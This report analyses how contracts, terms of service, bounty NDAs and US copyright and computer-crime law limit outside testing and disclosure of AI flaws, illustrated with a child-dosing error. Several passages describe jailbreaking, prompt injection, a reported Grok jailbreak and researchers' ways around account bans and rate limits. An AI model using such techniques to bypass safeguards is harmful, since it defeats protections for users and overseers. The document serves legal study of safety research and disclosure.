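# Contracts and Laws That Suppress Reports of AI Flaws, and How Other Industries Removed Such Restraints

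## Who finds AI flaws, and what can stop them from reporting?

Several kinds of contract and law limit who may test an AI system and what testers may say about the results. Employees promise secrecy when they join an AI company, hospitals accept confidentiality terms to buy a product, and chatbot users accept rules that may forbid probing the system. Companies write most of these terms for ordinary commercial reasons, but the terms can also hide dangerous faults from people who could repair or avoid them. Lawmakers have limited many comparable restraints in health software, security research, finance and consumer products.

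### Flaws, incidents and vulnerabilities

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid fever medicine to give a two-year-old, and the chatbot confuses two strengths of the medicine and recommends three times the correct dose. That behaviour is a *flaw*, meaning any condition or behaviour of an AI system that leads to unsafe, insecure or otherwise undesirable effects, whether or not harm has yet occurred. If the parent follows the advice and the child falls ill, there has also been an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A *vulnerability* is one kind of flaw, a security weakness that an attacker could exploit. The chatbot would have one if a stranger could make it misstate doses by planting hidden text on a web page. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting form, also treats "flaw" as the broadest category.

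The example is invented but plausible. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of six chatbots on three antibiotic-dosing cases, two of them about children, between July and September 2025. The answers agreed with the published literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% to 94% across products. When one person repeated the same question, the recommended daily doses could differ by up to 1000%. These were hard cases involving critically ill patients with failing kidneys, and the models are now old, so the figures don't show how often a current chatbot gets a fever medicine wrong. However, it took kidney specialists and pharmacists to recognise the errors. Medication errors are also about as common in children as in adults but have much more potential to do harm, according to *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), a paper on liability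 for AI misdiagnosis.

A developer's own staff will miss some errors of this kind because they cannot foresee every setting in which people will use a general-purpose system. Many flaws appear only after release, when, as Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) points out, millions of people are using the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that outside testers are more numerous and varied than any internal team and have no commercial tie to the developer. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a review of audits in the Global South, provides some direct evidence. In every system its auditors examined, they found material problems that the institution using the system had not identified, in several cases because nobody had run the relevant analysis. This is the auditors' account of their own work, and it concerns institutions that deployed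 systems rather than the firms that built them. Still, those institutions probably would not have learned of the problems otherwise.

Many researchers never report the flaws they discover, according to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Legal risk is only part of the reason. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that many researchers did not know the channels existed, and that only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Some flaws would therefore go unreported even if every legal restraint were removed.

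### Why companies ask for secrecy

Test records may reveal training methods or unreleased products, and either would help competitors. In *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket*, Lanza (2026) accepts that protecting trade secrets is a legitimate and important interest, but argues that workers' confidentiality agreements go well beyond it and that American courts enforce them far too readily.

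Companies also want time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Longpre and Appel observe that a flaw in one AI system often turns up in similar ones, so early publication can expose several companies' users. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, then publishes after an agreed time or once it is fixed.

Rules against probing also serve to deter misuse. A criminal seeking dangerous instructions and a researcher checking whether the chatbot refuses to give them may type the same words, and the company sees only the account activity. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the security firm CrowdStrike's count of more than ninety organisations whose AI tools received malicious prompts from attackers during 2025.

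Secrecy agreements can even increase scrutiny, because developers would probably show outside evaluators less without them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which examines how such evaluators could work inside AI companies, lists these agreements among the ways a developer can manage its legal and reputational risk.

These reasons deserve more weight for some flaws than for others. For example, learning that a chatbot misstates the dose of a fever medicine would help a parent a good deal and be of little use to an attacker.

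### Four people find the same error

A *nondisclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract to keep specified information secret. A *non-disparagement clause* is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true or public information. A *gag clause* is, more broadly, any contract term that stops a customer, worker or researcher from telling others about a product's faults. An NDA acts as a gag clause if its definition of confidential information covers the fault.

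Now let four people come across the dosing error in turn.

| Finder | Restraint | Who can enforce it | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the developer | Employment NDA, perhaps a non-disparagement clause | The employer | Dismissal, damages, injunction, loss of equity |
| Hired evaluator | Evaluation contract | The developer | Damages, injunction, no access to the next model |
| Hospital that bought the system | Purchase contract | The seller | Damages, injunction, loss of the software |
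| Unaffiliated researcher | Terms of service | The company that runs the chatbot | Loss of the account, possibly a lawsuit |

Damages are money paid for the loss that a breach caused. An injunction here is a court order to stop speaking, and defying it is a separate offence against the court.

An employee who sees an error in an internal test log has very likely signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Lanza cites an estimate that nearly 90% of US firms use NDAs and that these cover more than half of the workforce. Under the prevailing rule, almost any information counts as confidential if the parties agreed that it would. The employer doesn't need to go to court to dismiss a worker who reports the error. The worker may also lose shares received as pay if a contract makes keeping them conditional on silence. Under a non-disparagement clause, it is no defence that the criticism was true. Wessel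 (2018) reports that appeal courts have allowed broader injunctions under such clauses than in defamation cases, reasoning that the speaker gave up free-speech rights by signing.

Hired evaluators find flaws during tests that the developer commissioned or permitted. The terms of their current contract may restrain them less than the hope of getting another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that developers take part voluntarily and hold much of the bargaining power over terms, so evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would lose them future access. A developer can apply this pressure without alleging a breach of contract.

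A pharmacist at the hospital notices the wrong dose on a screen. The hospital signed the purchase contract, but it can pass the restriction on to the pharmacist through its staff rules. In court, the hospital is at a disadvantage because, with its lawyers and budget, it seems better able than a single worker to resist the seller. Lanza explains that judges presume agreements between businesses to be reasonable because they assume both sides could bargain.

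The researcher has negotiated no contract with the company and owes it no duty as a worker or contractor, but is bound by the *terms of service*, the standard contract that users accept to use a product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found that these terms often prohibit safety research outright, which in effect threatens researchers with bans or legal action. Apart from any contract, researchers may also be liable under Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical locks, or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access.

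### When a click makes a contract

Hardly anyone reads terms of service, but courts can enforce them against users who haven't. In *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the test for users who had no actual knowledge of the terms. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must take some action that unambiguously shows assent.

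The design of the page therefore matters a great deal. Under a "clickwrap", the user ticks a box solely to accept the terms, and under a "scrollwrap", the user has to scroll through them first. Under a "sign-in wrap", a notice near the button links to the terms, and the user only has to press the button to continue. The court recalled an earlier case in which the contract failed because the notice told users that they agreed by "signing up" while the button read "Continue".

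AI companies have also lost in court because users did not get proper notice of their terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) say that anyone using its services agrees to them, but under the Ninth Circuit's test that statement has little effect if the user never had proper notice of the document. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts *Skaggs v. X.ai*, a 2026 case about the chatbot Grok. The court thought the plaintiff should have expected some terms because he had opened an optional account and used it repeatedly, but the terms still did not bind him. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* explains that xAI had used a linked notice instead of a clickwrap and had displayed the notice too faintly. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) summarises another 2026 case, in which users of the app Cleo AI got different results depending on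 which version of the screen they had seen.

These rulings protect the researcher in the example less than they seem to. They dealt with where and how a dispute would be heard, and none involved a company enforcing a ban on testing. A careful researcher will also have read the terms, and so can hardly argue that the notice was too hard to see. Even a researcher who is not bound by the terms has no evident right to keep the account.

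### What trade-secret law adds

A company can sometimes sue without relying on a contract. Title 18 of the U.S. Code protects business and technical information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and the information has economic value because others do not know it. It is unlawful to acquire the secret by improper means or to disclose it in breach of a duty of secrecy. The court can issue an injunction and award damages. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, it can also award up to twice that amount in additional damages.

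The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering, meaning working out how a product operates by examining it, from its definition of improper means. So a researcher who puts ordinary questions to a public chatbot and writes down the wrong doses it gives has probably taken no trade secret. An employee who copies the internal test log is in a much weaker position. But a contract, such as the terms of service, may still forbid reverse engineering. As Lanza describes, a signed NDA also helps an employer prove that information was secret, and if the trade-secret claim fails, the employer may still win for breach of contract. Many workers who face several claims at once give in.

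The U.S. Code gives individuals immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if they sue those workers over trade secrets. The employee and an individual evaluator could both use the immunity, but only if they suspect that the dosing error breaks a law, which it may not. The immunity does not cover a warning to parents, and its text does not mention claims for breach of contract.

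### When courts refuse to enforce silence

Judges can refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a promise of silence. The usual statement of the rule is section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. As Duquesne Law's *The Trump/Clifford Non-Disclosure Agreement* explains, a court must refuse when the public interest "clearly outweighs" the interest in enforcement, and the word "clearly" favours the company.

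Courts have applied the rule most readily where silence would obstruct the authorities. Garfield, writing in the *Cornell Law Review* in 1998, found that courts routinely refused enforcement in only a few narrow areas, such as contracts to conceal a crime or suppress a witness's testimony. In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), the California Court of Appeal refused to enforce a settlement that barred a customer from telling regulators about a securities agent's misconduct. *Don't Fear NDAs*, a guide by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists further examples, including a 1987 decision that stopped a company from using settlements to keep employees from giving information to the federal agency that handles job discrimination. In 1995 a federal court in New York went somewhat further, saying that people may not validly agree to hide facts about potential violations of federal law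 (quoted in Adams, *Whistleblowers and Confidentiality Agreements*).

In the dosing error example, these cases give good protection to someone who tells a regulator about suspected illegality, but much less to someone who publishes a flaw that is dangerous but breaks no law. Courts also weigh the competing interests only after the person has spoken, so the speaker has to risk a lawsuit to find out whether they are protected.

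### Testing, publishing and fear

A ban on testing prevents people from discovering flaws. It mainly affects researchers, whose account terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A ban on publishing stops people from reporting flaws they have already found, and is the main difficulty for employees, evaluators and hospitals. Lifting one ban does not lift the other, so a researcher who is free to publish will still have no findings to report if the company forbids testing.

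A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up lawful speech or research because they fear the consequences. A contract clause can have this effect even if no one enforces it or it is unenforceable, because few workers can risk finding out. Safe harbors are meant to reduce this fear for good-faith researchers, who test in order to find and fix flaws and take care to avoid harm. A legal safe harbor protects them from legal action, while a technical safe harbor is a promise not to close their accounts.

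The best measurement of silence under NDAs comes from outside AI. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence* (2026), studied Glassdoor reviews of employers after California, New Jersey and Illinois barred firms from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), average ratings fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers wrote longer lists of drawbacks but not of advantages. Workers also hid their identities less often, which suggests that they were less afraid. The negative information increased most in industries where NDAs were more common, which makes a coincidental change in mood a less likely explanation.

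The study concerns bad workplaces, not faulty products, and it cannot separate the effects of workers' legal rights from those of their fears, because the new laws changed both. The evidence for AI is mostly testimony. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* records that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbor. The signatures show that the worry is widespread among people who do this work, but not how many flaws have gone unreported because of it.

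## What do AI companies' terms forbid outside researchers to do?

AI companies' terms of service usually require users to obey a separate usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of the system. Anyone who breaks the policy therefore breaks the contract. Most of the prohibited uses are crimes or abuses, such as fraud or building weapons, but some are ordinary methods of safety research.

### Testing

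OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI defines neither phrase. It allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a passage about training rival models, so a researcher cannot be sure that the permission covers safety tests. OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output".

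Suppose a researcher wants to know how often ChatGPT gets a child's dose of fever medicine wrong. Asking once is ordinary use, but asking five hundred times and scoring the answers could count as benchmarking, which OpenAI allows, or as unsolicited safety testing, which it forbids. Using a script to ask the questions in the consumer app probably also counts as extracting output automatically. Developers can run such scripts through the API, a paid connection to the model with its own business terms. But parents use the app, which may answer differently, so a test through the API could miss the flaw.

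Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is clearer on this point. It requires users to get Anthropic's permission before they intentionally bypass its guardrails, for example by "jailbreaking or prompt injection". Jailbreaking means wording a request to get around the model's safeguards, and prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the model reads. Asking a plain question about doses involves neither, and Anthropic asks users to report answers that seem inaccurate or harmful. A researcher who wanted to test whether jailbreaking could make the chatbot recommend an overdose would need permission.

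SpaceXSI (2026), which was formerly called xAI and makes the chatbot Grok, bans jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting" in its policy of 14 August 2026. Adversarial prompting could mean asking any question designed to provoke a mistake, as many tests do. The company exempts members of an official "Red Team", a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and anyone with its written consent. People who use Grok inside the social network X are under X's terms instead (SpaceXSI, *Terms of Service*, 2026).

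The image generator Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 27 May, have no clause on jailbreaking, but they forbid users to reverse engineer the service or use automated tools. Because of the ban on automated tools, a researcher who wants to measure how often Midjourney produces a certain kind of image has to generate every image manually.

### Publishing

Neither these usage policies nor Midjourney's terms contain a general ban on publishing test results. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act would limit a company's ability to impose one on ordinary customers. Restrictions on publishing come mainly from bug bounties, programmes in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws.

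Everyone who joins Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Members may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". OpenAI (2026) also requires an NDA for its private biology bounty, which rewards people who find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's 2023 security bounty also forbade participants to publish the vulnerabilities they submitted, according to TechTarget.

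The case for keeping a jailbreak secret is strong while people can still use it to get advice on biological weapons. It weakens once the company has fixed the problem, although the same jailbreak may still work on a competitor's model.

A researcher can also report a security flaw without joining a bounty, but OpenAI states that people who send it an encrypted incident report must share the information "unconditionally". That seems to prevent researchers from making the report conditional on a publication date, a common feature of coordinated disclosure.

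| Company and date of rules | Bypassing safeguards | Automated querying | Publishing findings | Protection for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Forbids "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" | Forbids automatic extraction in consumer products; sells API access | No general ban; NDA for biology bounty | Safe harbor in bounty rules (2024 version); exceptions for chosen partners |
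| Anthropic, current policy, undated | Forbids it without "prior authorization" | Forbids automated account creation and "spammy behavior" | No general ban; NDA for safety bounty | Authorisation; verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences |
| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | Forbids it without "official written consent" | Forbids unauthorised bots and scripts | No general ban | Exemption for official red team |
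| Midjourney, 27 May 2026 | No specific clause | Forbids all automated tools | No general ban | None |

Google's rules are less clear. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails. Google's terms were broad, vague and spread across a general policy on generative AI, Gemini API terms and wider API terms. Davidson and colleagues found it difficult to tell which document applied to which product.

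Researchers can download Meta's Llama models and test them on their own computers, so there is no account for Meta to suspend. But the Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if the model's outputs were used in intellectual property litigation, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

### Enforcement without a lawsuit

A company can stop a test without going to court because it controls the tester's account. Anthropic runs automatic detection and monitoring, and some of its safeguards block an answer as the model produces it. A block does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Midjourney's moderators may warn users, give them a "time-out" or block them, according to wording captured in September 2026 by ConductAtlas,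 a website that tracks companies' terms.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The total covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many researchers were affected. But with that many bans, staff probably could not look into each user's purpose.

The terms give companies wide discretion to close accounts. Both OpenAI and SpaceXSI may close an account if its use "could cause risk or harm" to the company. Read literally, this could include embarrassment over a published flaw, though the clause is clearly aimed at misuse. SpaceXSI can close an account without notice and gives no refund unless the law requires one. Midjourney may ban people "at any time, and for any reason".

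Losing the account usually ends the study, because the researcher can no longer repeat the test to answer a critic or check whether the company has fixed the flaw. Other projects that rely on the same model stop too. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account, and SpaceXSI bars anyone it has removed before. OpenAI and SpaceXSI accept appeals, but Midjourney's terms offer only the general dispute procedure, which leads to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court.

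A company could also sue. OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to arbitration but let the company ask a court to stop unauthorised use. Under a standard clause, OpenAI keeps its rights even when it doesn't enforce them, so a researcher doesn't gain permission because the company has tolerated similar tests for years. Grok users agree to cover SpaceXSI's losses and legal fees from any violation of its terms, which could be serious for someone without an employer to pay them.

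### The 2024 assessment of seven developers

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors published the first detailed comparison of how AI developers treated outside testers. They read the public policies for each company's main system and rated whether the company met a series of criteria fully, partly or not at all. The criteria included access for researchers, legal protection, and how the company explained and reviewed its enforcement decisions. These were the ratings most relevant to a researcher who feared suspension:

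| Developer | Legal protection for good-faith testing | Explained enforcement process | Gave users reasons | Offered appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some model-safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but allowed stress testing if the tester reported harmful outputs | No | No | No |
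| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

No company fully protected research beyond conventional security. OpenAI came closest, but it widened its protection only after seeing a draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by the findings would also decide whether to protect the researcher. Longpre and colleagues proposed legal and technical safe harbors in response.

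The ratings cover only companies' written policies. For evidence of how companies behaved, the paper relied on its authors' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. The authors knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, most often Midjourney. They described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot check how many suspensions there were or whether they were justified. The authors were also arguing for a change in policy. But they acknowledged that their sample left out people whom the rules had deterred from starting research, so it may have understated the problem.

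### What has changed since

OpenAI now invites more outside testing than it did in 2024, but on narrow terms. A 2024 version of its security bounty rules promised a safe harbor for vulnerability research that followed its guidelines. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty for problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. SecurityWeek reports that the new bounty follows the security bounty's rules with some additions, so the safe harbor may well extend to it.

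OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A wrong dose for a two-year-old meets the first condition but might fail the second, because a model that occasionally misstates doses may have no single fault to repair. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) from its policy for assigning CVE numbers, the public identifiers used to track a security vulnerability across products.

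The ban on unsolicited safety testing applies alongside these programmes. OpenAI does not mention the ban in its summary of the November 2026 changes, so the clause probably predates them.

At the time of the 2024 assessment, Anthropic's safe harbor left out "adversarial testing". The company now pays for some jailbreaks through its safety bounty, and its verification programmes let approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences work with adjusted safeguards. But it can also now suspend users if it only suspects that they may have broken its rules. An earlier version of its *Usage Policy* said it could do so if it learned that they had.

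Longpre and colleagues did not assess xAI. In January 2025 xAI let people circumvent Grok's safeguards if they had its "official blessing". Its August 2026 policy requires written consent, which is harder to get informally but gives the researcher something to show in a dispute.

According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney's December 2023 terms included a warning to customers who knowingly infringed intellectual property and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The sentence is gone from the 2026 terms, but Midjourney still threatens legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who uses the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Researchers testing whether the service copies protected images have to try to make it do so, and the terms contain no exception for research.

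### Bans, and research that went ahead

The artist Reid Southen ran that kind of test and, with the scientist Gary Marcus, published evidence in January 2024 that Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

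This is the best-documented case of a company cutting off someone who was investigating its AI system. The account comes largely from one side, since Southen co-wrote both the original article and the 2024 assessment. Midjourney gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether it objected to the research, the publicity or possible copyright infringement. The consequences for someone planning a similar test would be the same whatever the reason.

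Some researchers publish despite such terms. Grok's maker had restricted attempts to circumvent its safeguards since at least January 2025, but in July 2026 researchers at the security firm Mindgard publicised a simple prompt that got Grok to produce sexual and violent images without explicitly asking for them. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT. A security firm can gain customers from such a finding, whereas a doctoral student who loses access to a model may lose part of a thesis.

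People who share jailbreaks also face risks on other companies' platforms. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that in December 2025 Reddit closed a forum about jailbreaking ChatGPT that had more than 229,000 users, and that X was changing its terms to make jailbreaking a punishable offence. The closure is weak evidence of suppressed research, because many of the forum's users were probably trying to get around the filters for their own purposes, not to report flaws.

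### How much research do the terms prevent?

The researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted described several ways they limited their own work. Some waited until others had published similar work without being punished. Some tested milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones, or text instead of images. Others shared results only with close contacts, which delayed public warnings and made the work harder to reproduce. These accounts are plausible and specific, but they come from informal conversations, and nobody recorded how common each practice was.

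Davidson and colleagues found that the terms could also affect fields far from security. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to infer people's emotions, which is a common task in social science, and both limit impersonation, which some psychology experiments require. But Davidson and colleagues studied only the wording of the rules and did not ask researchers what research they had given up. They suggest interviews as the next step.

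Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, would sue them. No one has produced a comparable count for AI, and the open letter of March 2024 shows only that AI researchers have similar worries. The X figure is a rough guide to AI research because it is self-reported and comes from another industry, and because Musk was unusually ready to threaten critics.

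Other evidence suggests that the chilling effect was not very strong. By early 2024 researchers had published dozens of papers on jailbreaks and other flaws in commercial models, even though most of those companies' terms prohibited the methods used. But Longpre and colleagues observed that most of this work concerned Meta's downloadable Llama models, which researchers can test without risking an account, or OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Fear of suspension could explain this pattern, but so could convenience, since Llama gave researchers deeper access and ChatGPT had the most users.

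The terms have probably changed which systems people test and how openly they share the results. Nobody has counted the reports researchers never made, and a count would rely on people remembering and admitting to work they had abandoned.

### Who gets permission

The companies say their rules are there to stop misuse, and the misuse is real. Davidson and colleagues cite reporting that people used Grok to make at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children between 25 December 2025 and early January 2026. If users could escape suspension by calling themselves researchers, many abusers would do so. Anthropic says its policy balances beneficial uses against potential harms. OpenAI accepts that some prohibited uses benefit society, and it may grant exceptions to "specific partners".

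Companies also approve some outside testing. Besides the bounties, OpenAI has had a researcher access programme that gives some applicants free credits, and Anthropic had a limited early-access scheme in 2024. These arrangements reduce the cost of testing and tell the company in advance who is attacking its system and why. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, it seems reasonable to check applicants first.

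Researchers object that the company under study chooses who may study it. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among their contacts that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get in. Applicants without connections might get no reply, or a rejection with no reason given. They attributed some of this to a backlog of applications and too few staff to read them, which is more innocent than favouritism but excludes the same people. Researchers in a country or language community that the company knows little about may struggle to get an invitation, even though they may be well placed to find flaws its staff have missed.

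Researchers who join a company's testing program may also have to give up the right to publish, as they do in Anthropic's safety bounty and OpenAI's biology bounty. Researchers outside these programs keep that right but may have to guess which tests the rules allow. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask what research exemptions its usage policy made and received no reply.

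## Do copyright and computer-crime laws forbid testing AI systems?

A researcher who breaks a company's terms of service while testing its chatbot has usually only broken a contract. But the test could have more serious legal consequences under two US laws. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) restricts unauthorised access to computers. Both allow private lawsuits and, in some cases, prosecution.

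Copyright and computer-crime laws probably don't forbid typing questions into a chatbot through a valid account, even if the questions break the company's terms of use. But this conclusion rests on a government office's opinion and on court cases about other kinds of computer use, and the risk rises for a researcher who keeps testing after the company has blocked their access.

### What Section 1201 counts as a lock

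Someone who copies a film from a DVD to sell it infringes copyright. If they break the disc's encryption to do so, they also violate Section 1201. Weinberg (2026) explains in *Unbalanced Interests* that breaking the encryption is unlawful even when the use that follows is legal, such as showing a clip in a media studies class. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Circumvention is a crime if it is wilful and for commercial gain.

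The law's reach depends on two definitions. A technical measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password prompt fits this definition because the password is the information. To "circumvent" a measure means to descramble or decrypt the work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the owner's authority.

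*Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (Authors Alliance, 2026) describes a December 2025 ruling in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* that robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated programs to leave some pages alone, does not count as a lock under anticircumvention law. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign on an open lawn. As of January 2026, courts had not yet decided harder cases about SearchGuard, a system Google uses to stop automated copying of its search results, which anyone can still read by making an ordinary search. A ruling that SearchGuard is a lock could affect AI testers, because a chatbot company might also block scripts while letting anyone use the service by hand.

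### How people obtain an exemption

The statute contains permanent exceptions for activities including reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. For other lawful uses, Congress created a review held every three years. Anyone may petition the US Copyright Office to exempt a class of works. Supporters file evidence, opponents respond, supporters reply, and the Office holds hearings. The head of the Office, the Register of Copyrights, then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the exemptions.

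Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention is hindering a use that does not infringe copyright, or probably will hinder one within three years. They must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. An exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it. It covers only the act of breaking the lock. Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools for doing so, so researchers may have to build their own.

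All this takes a lot of work. Weinberg counted 96 parties and more than 1,000 pages of filings in the 2023–24 round, most of them from people with no financial interest in the result. Yet copyright owners seldom use the provision in court. Weinberg found 34 lawsuits that invoked it between October 2018 and October 2024. Only about a dozen had much to do with its purpose, and each of those also alleged ordinary copyright infringement. Weinberg wants Congress to reform or abolish the provision, and a search of legal databases misses threats that never reached a court. Still, the small number of cases suggests that researchers are unlikely to be sued under Section 1201.

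### The petition for AI research

In the 2023–24 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". Weiss filed no opening evidence and did not take part in the hearings, but others took up the request. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, asked the Office to cover research on other harmful outputs too. A group of academics joined them, including several who wrote the 2024 comparison of AI companies' policies. The supporters settled on the name "AI trustworthiness research" for this work. They feared that the existing exemption for security research did not cover faults that can occur without an attacker, such as discrimination. It might also not cover testing whether a chatbot misstates a child's dose.

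The request had some support in government. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records letters from Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section that stressed the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the Register of Copyrights on exemptions, went further and supported granting an exemption.

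The opponents were ACT | The App Association, two bodies that manage the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition filing as Joint Creators II. They thought the request was far too broad. Manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions, so an exemption for any device running AI might let people break the locks on films. They also argued that Congress should set AI policy, and that the supporters had not identified any lock that researchers needed to break. In their view, the companies' terms of service were the obstacle, and the Copyright Office has no power to release anyone from a contract.

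In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption because she did not think Section 1201 was stopping the researchers. She agreed with much of the supporters' case. She wrote that the research was socially important and that, if it involved any copying that needed a defence, all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favour the researchers.

She first narrowed the question to generative AI systems that run on the provider's computers and that people use over the internet, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, because all the evidence of obstruction concerned these. The supporters' draft would have helped little with such systems, because it covered testing "with the authorization of the owner or operator" of the computer, and a researcher who has the company's authorisation doesn't need an exemption.

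### Accounts, rate limits and safeguards

The supporters had named three kinds of barrier that researchers might need to get past: accounts, limits on the number of requests, and safeguards on the model's output.

A login system is a standard example of a lock, and the Register accepted that breaking through one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers said that after a suspension they only opened a new account with another credit card and phone number, or borrowed a colleague's account. Most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that entering valid credentials does not circumvent a login system, even without permission to use them. The Register added that she was not endorsing this conduct, only finding that it falls outside Section 1201.

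**Rate limits.** A rate limit stops a user from sending too many requests in a given time. It doesn't require a password or other information to let the user in, so in the Register's view it doesn't control access in the statute's sense. One method supporters described was a script that waits longer each time the service refuses a request. She thought this was closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it, and noted that OpenAI explained how to do it in its own documentation. Another method was to send requests from several internet addresses. For this she relied on a 2016 case in which a court rejected a Section 1201 claim because a website had blocked traffic from some internet providers but not others. She admitted that there was little evidence on this method.

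AI companies' safeguards include filters that check what users type and what the model answers, hidden instructions added to each request, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. According to the Register of Copyrights, none of these requires a user to supply anything to gain access. An almost unlimited variety of requests will pass through them, and the line between allowed and blocked requests is unclear even to people who aren't trying to cross it. One study in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of content related to phishing, a kind of online fraud, even when no one was trying to evade them.

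She also doubted that a jailbreak was circumvention. The system processes a cleverly worded request like any other, and the safeguard is still in place afterwards. If the company then punishes the user, it does so based on its reading of its own terms, not because anyone has tampered with the safeguard.

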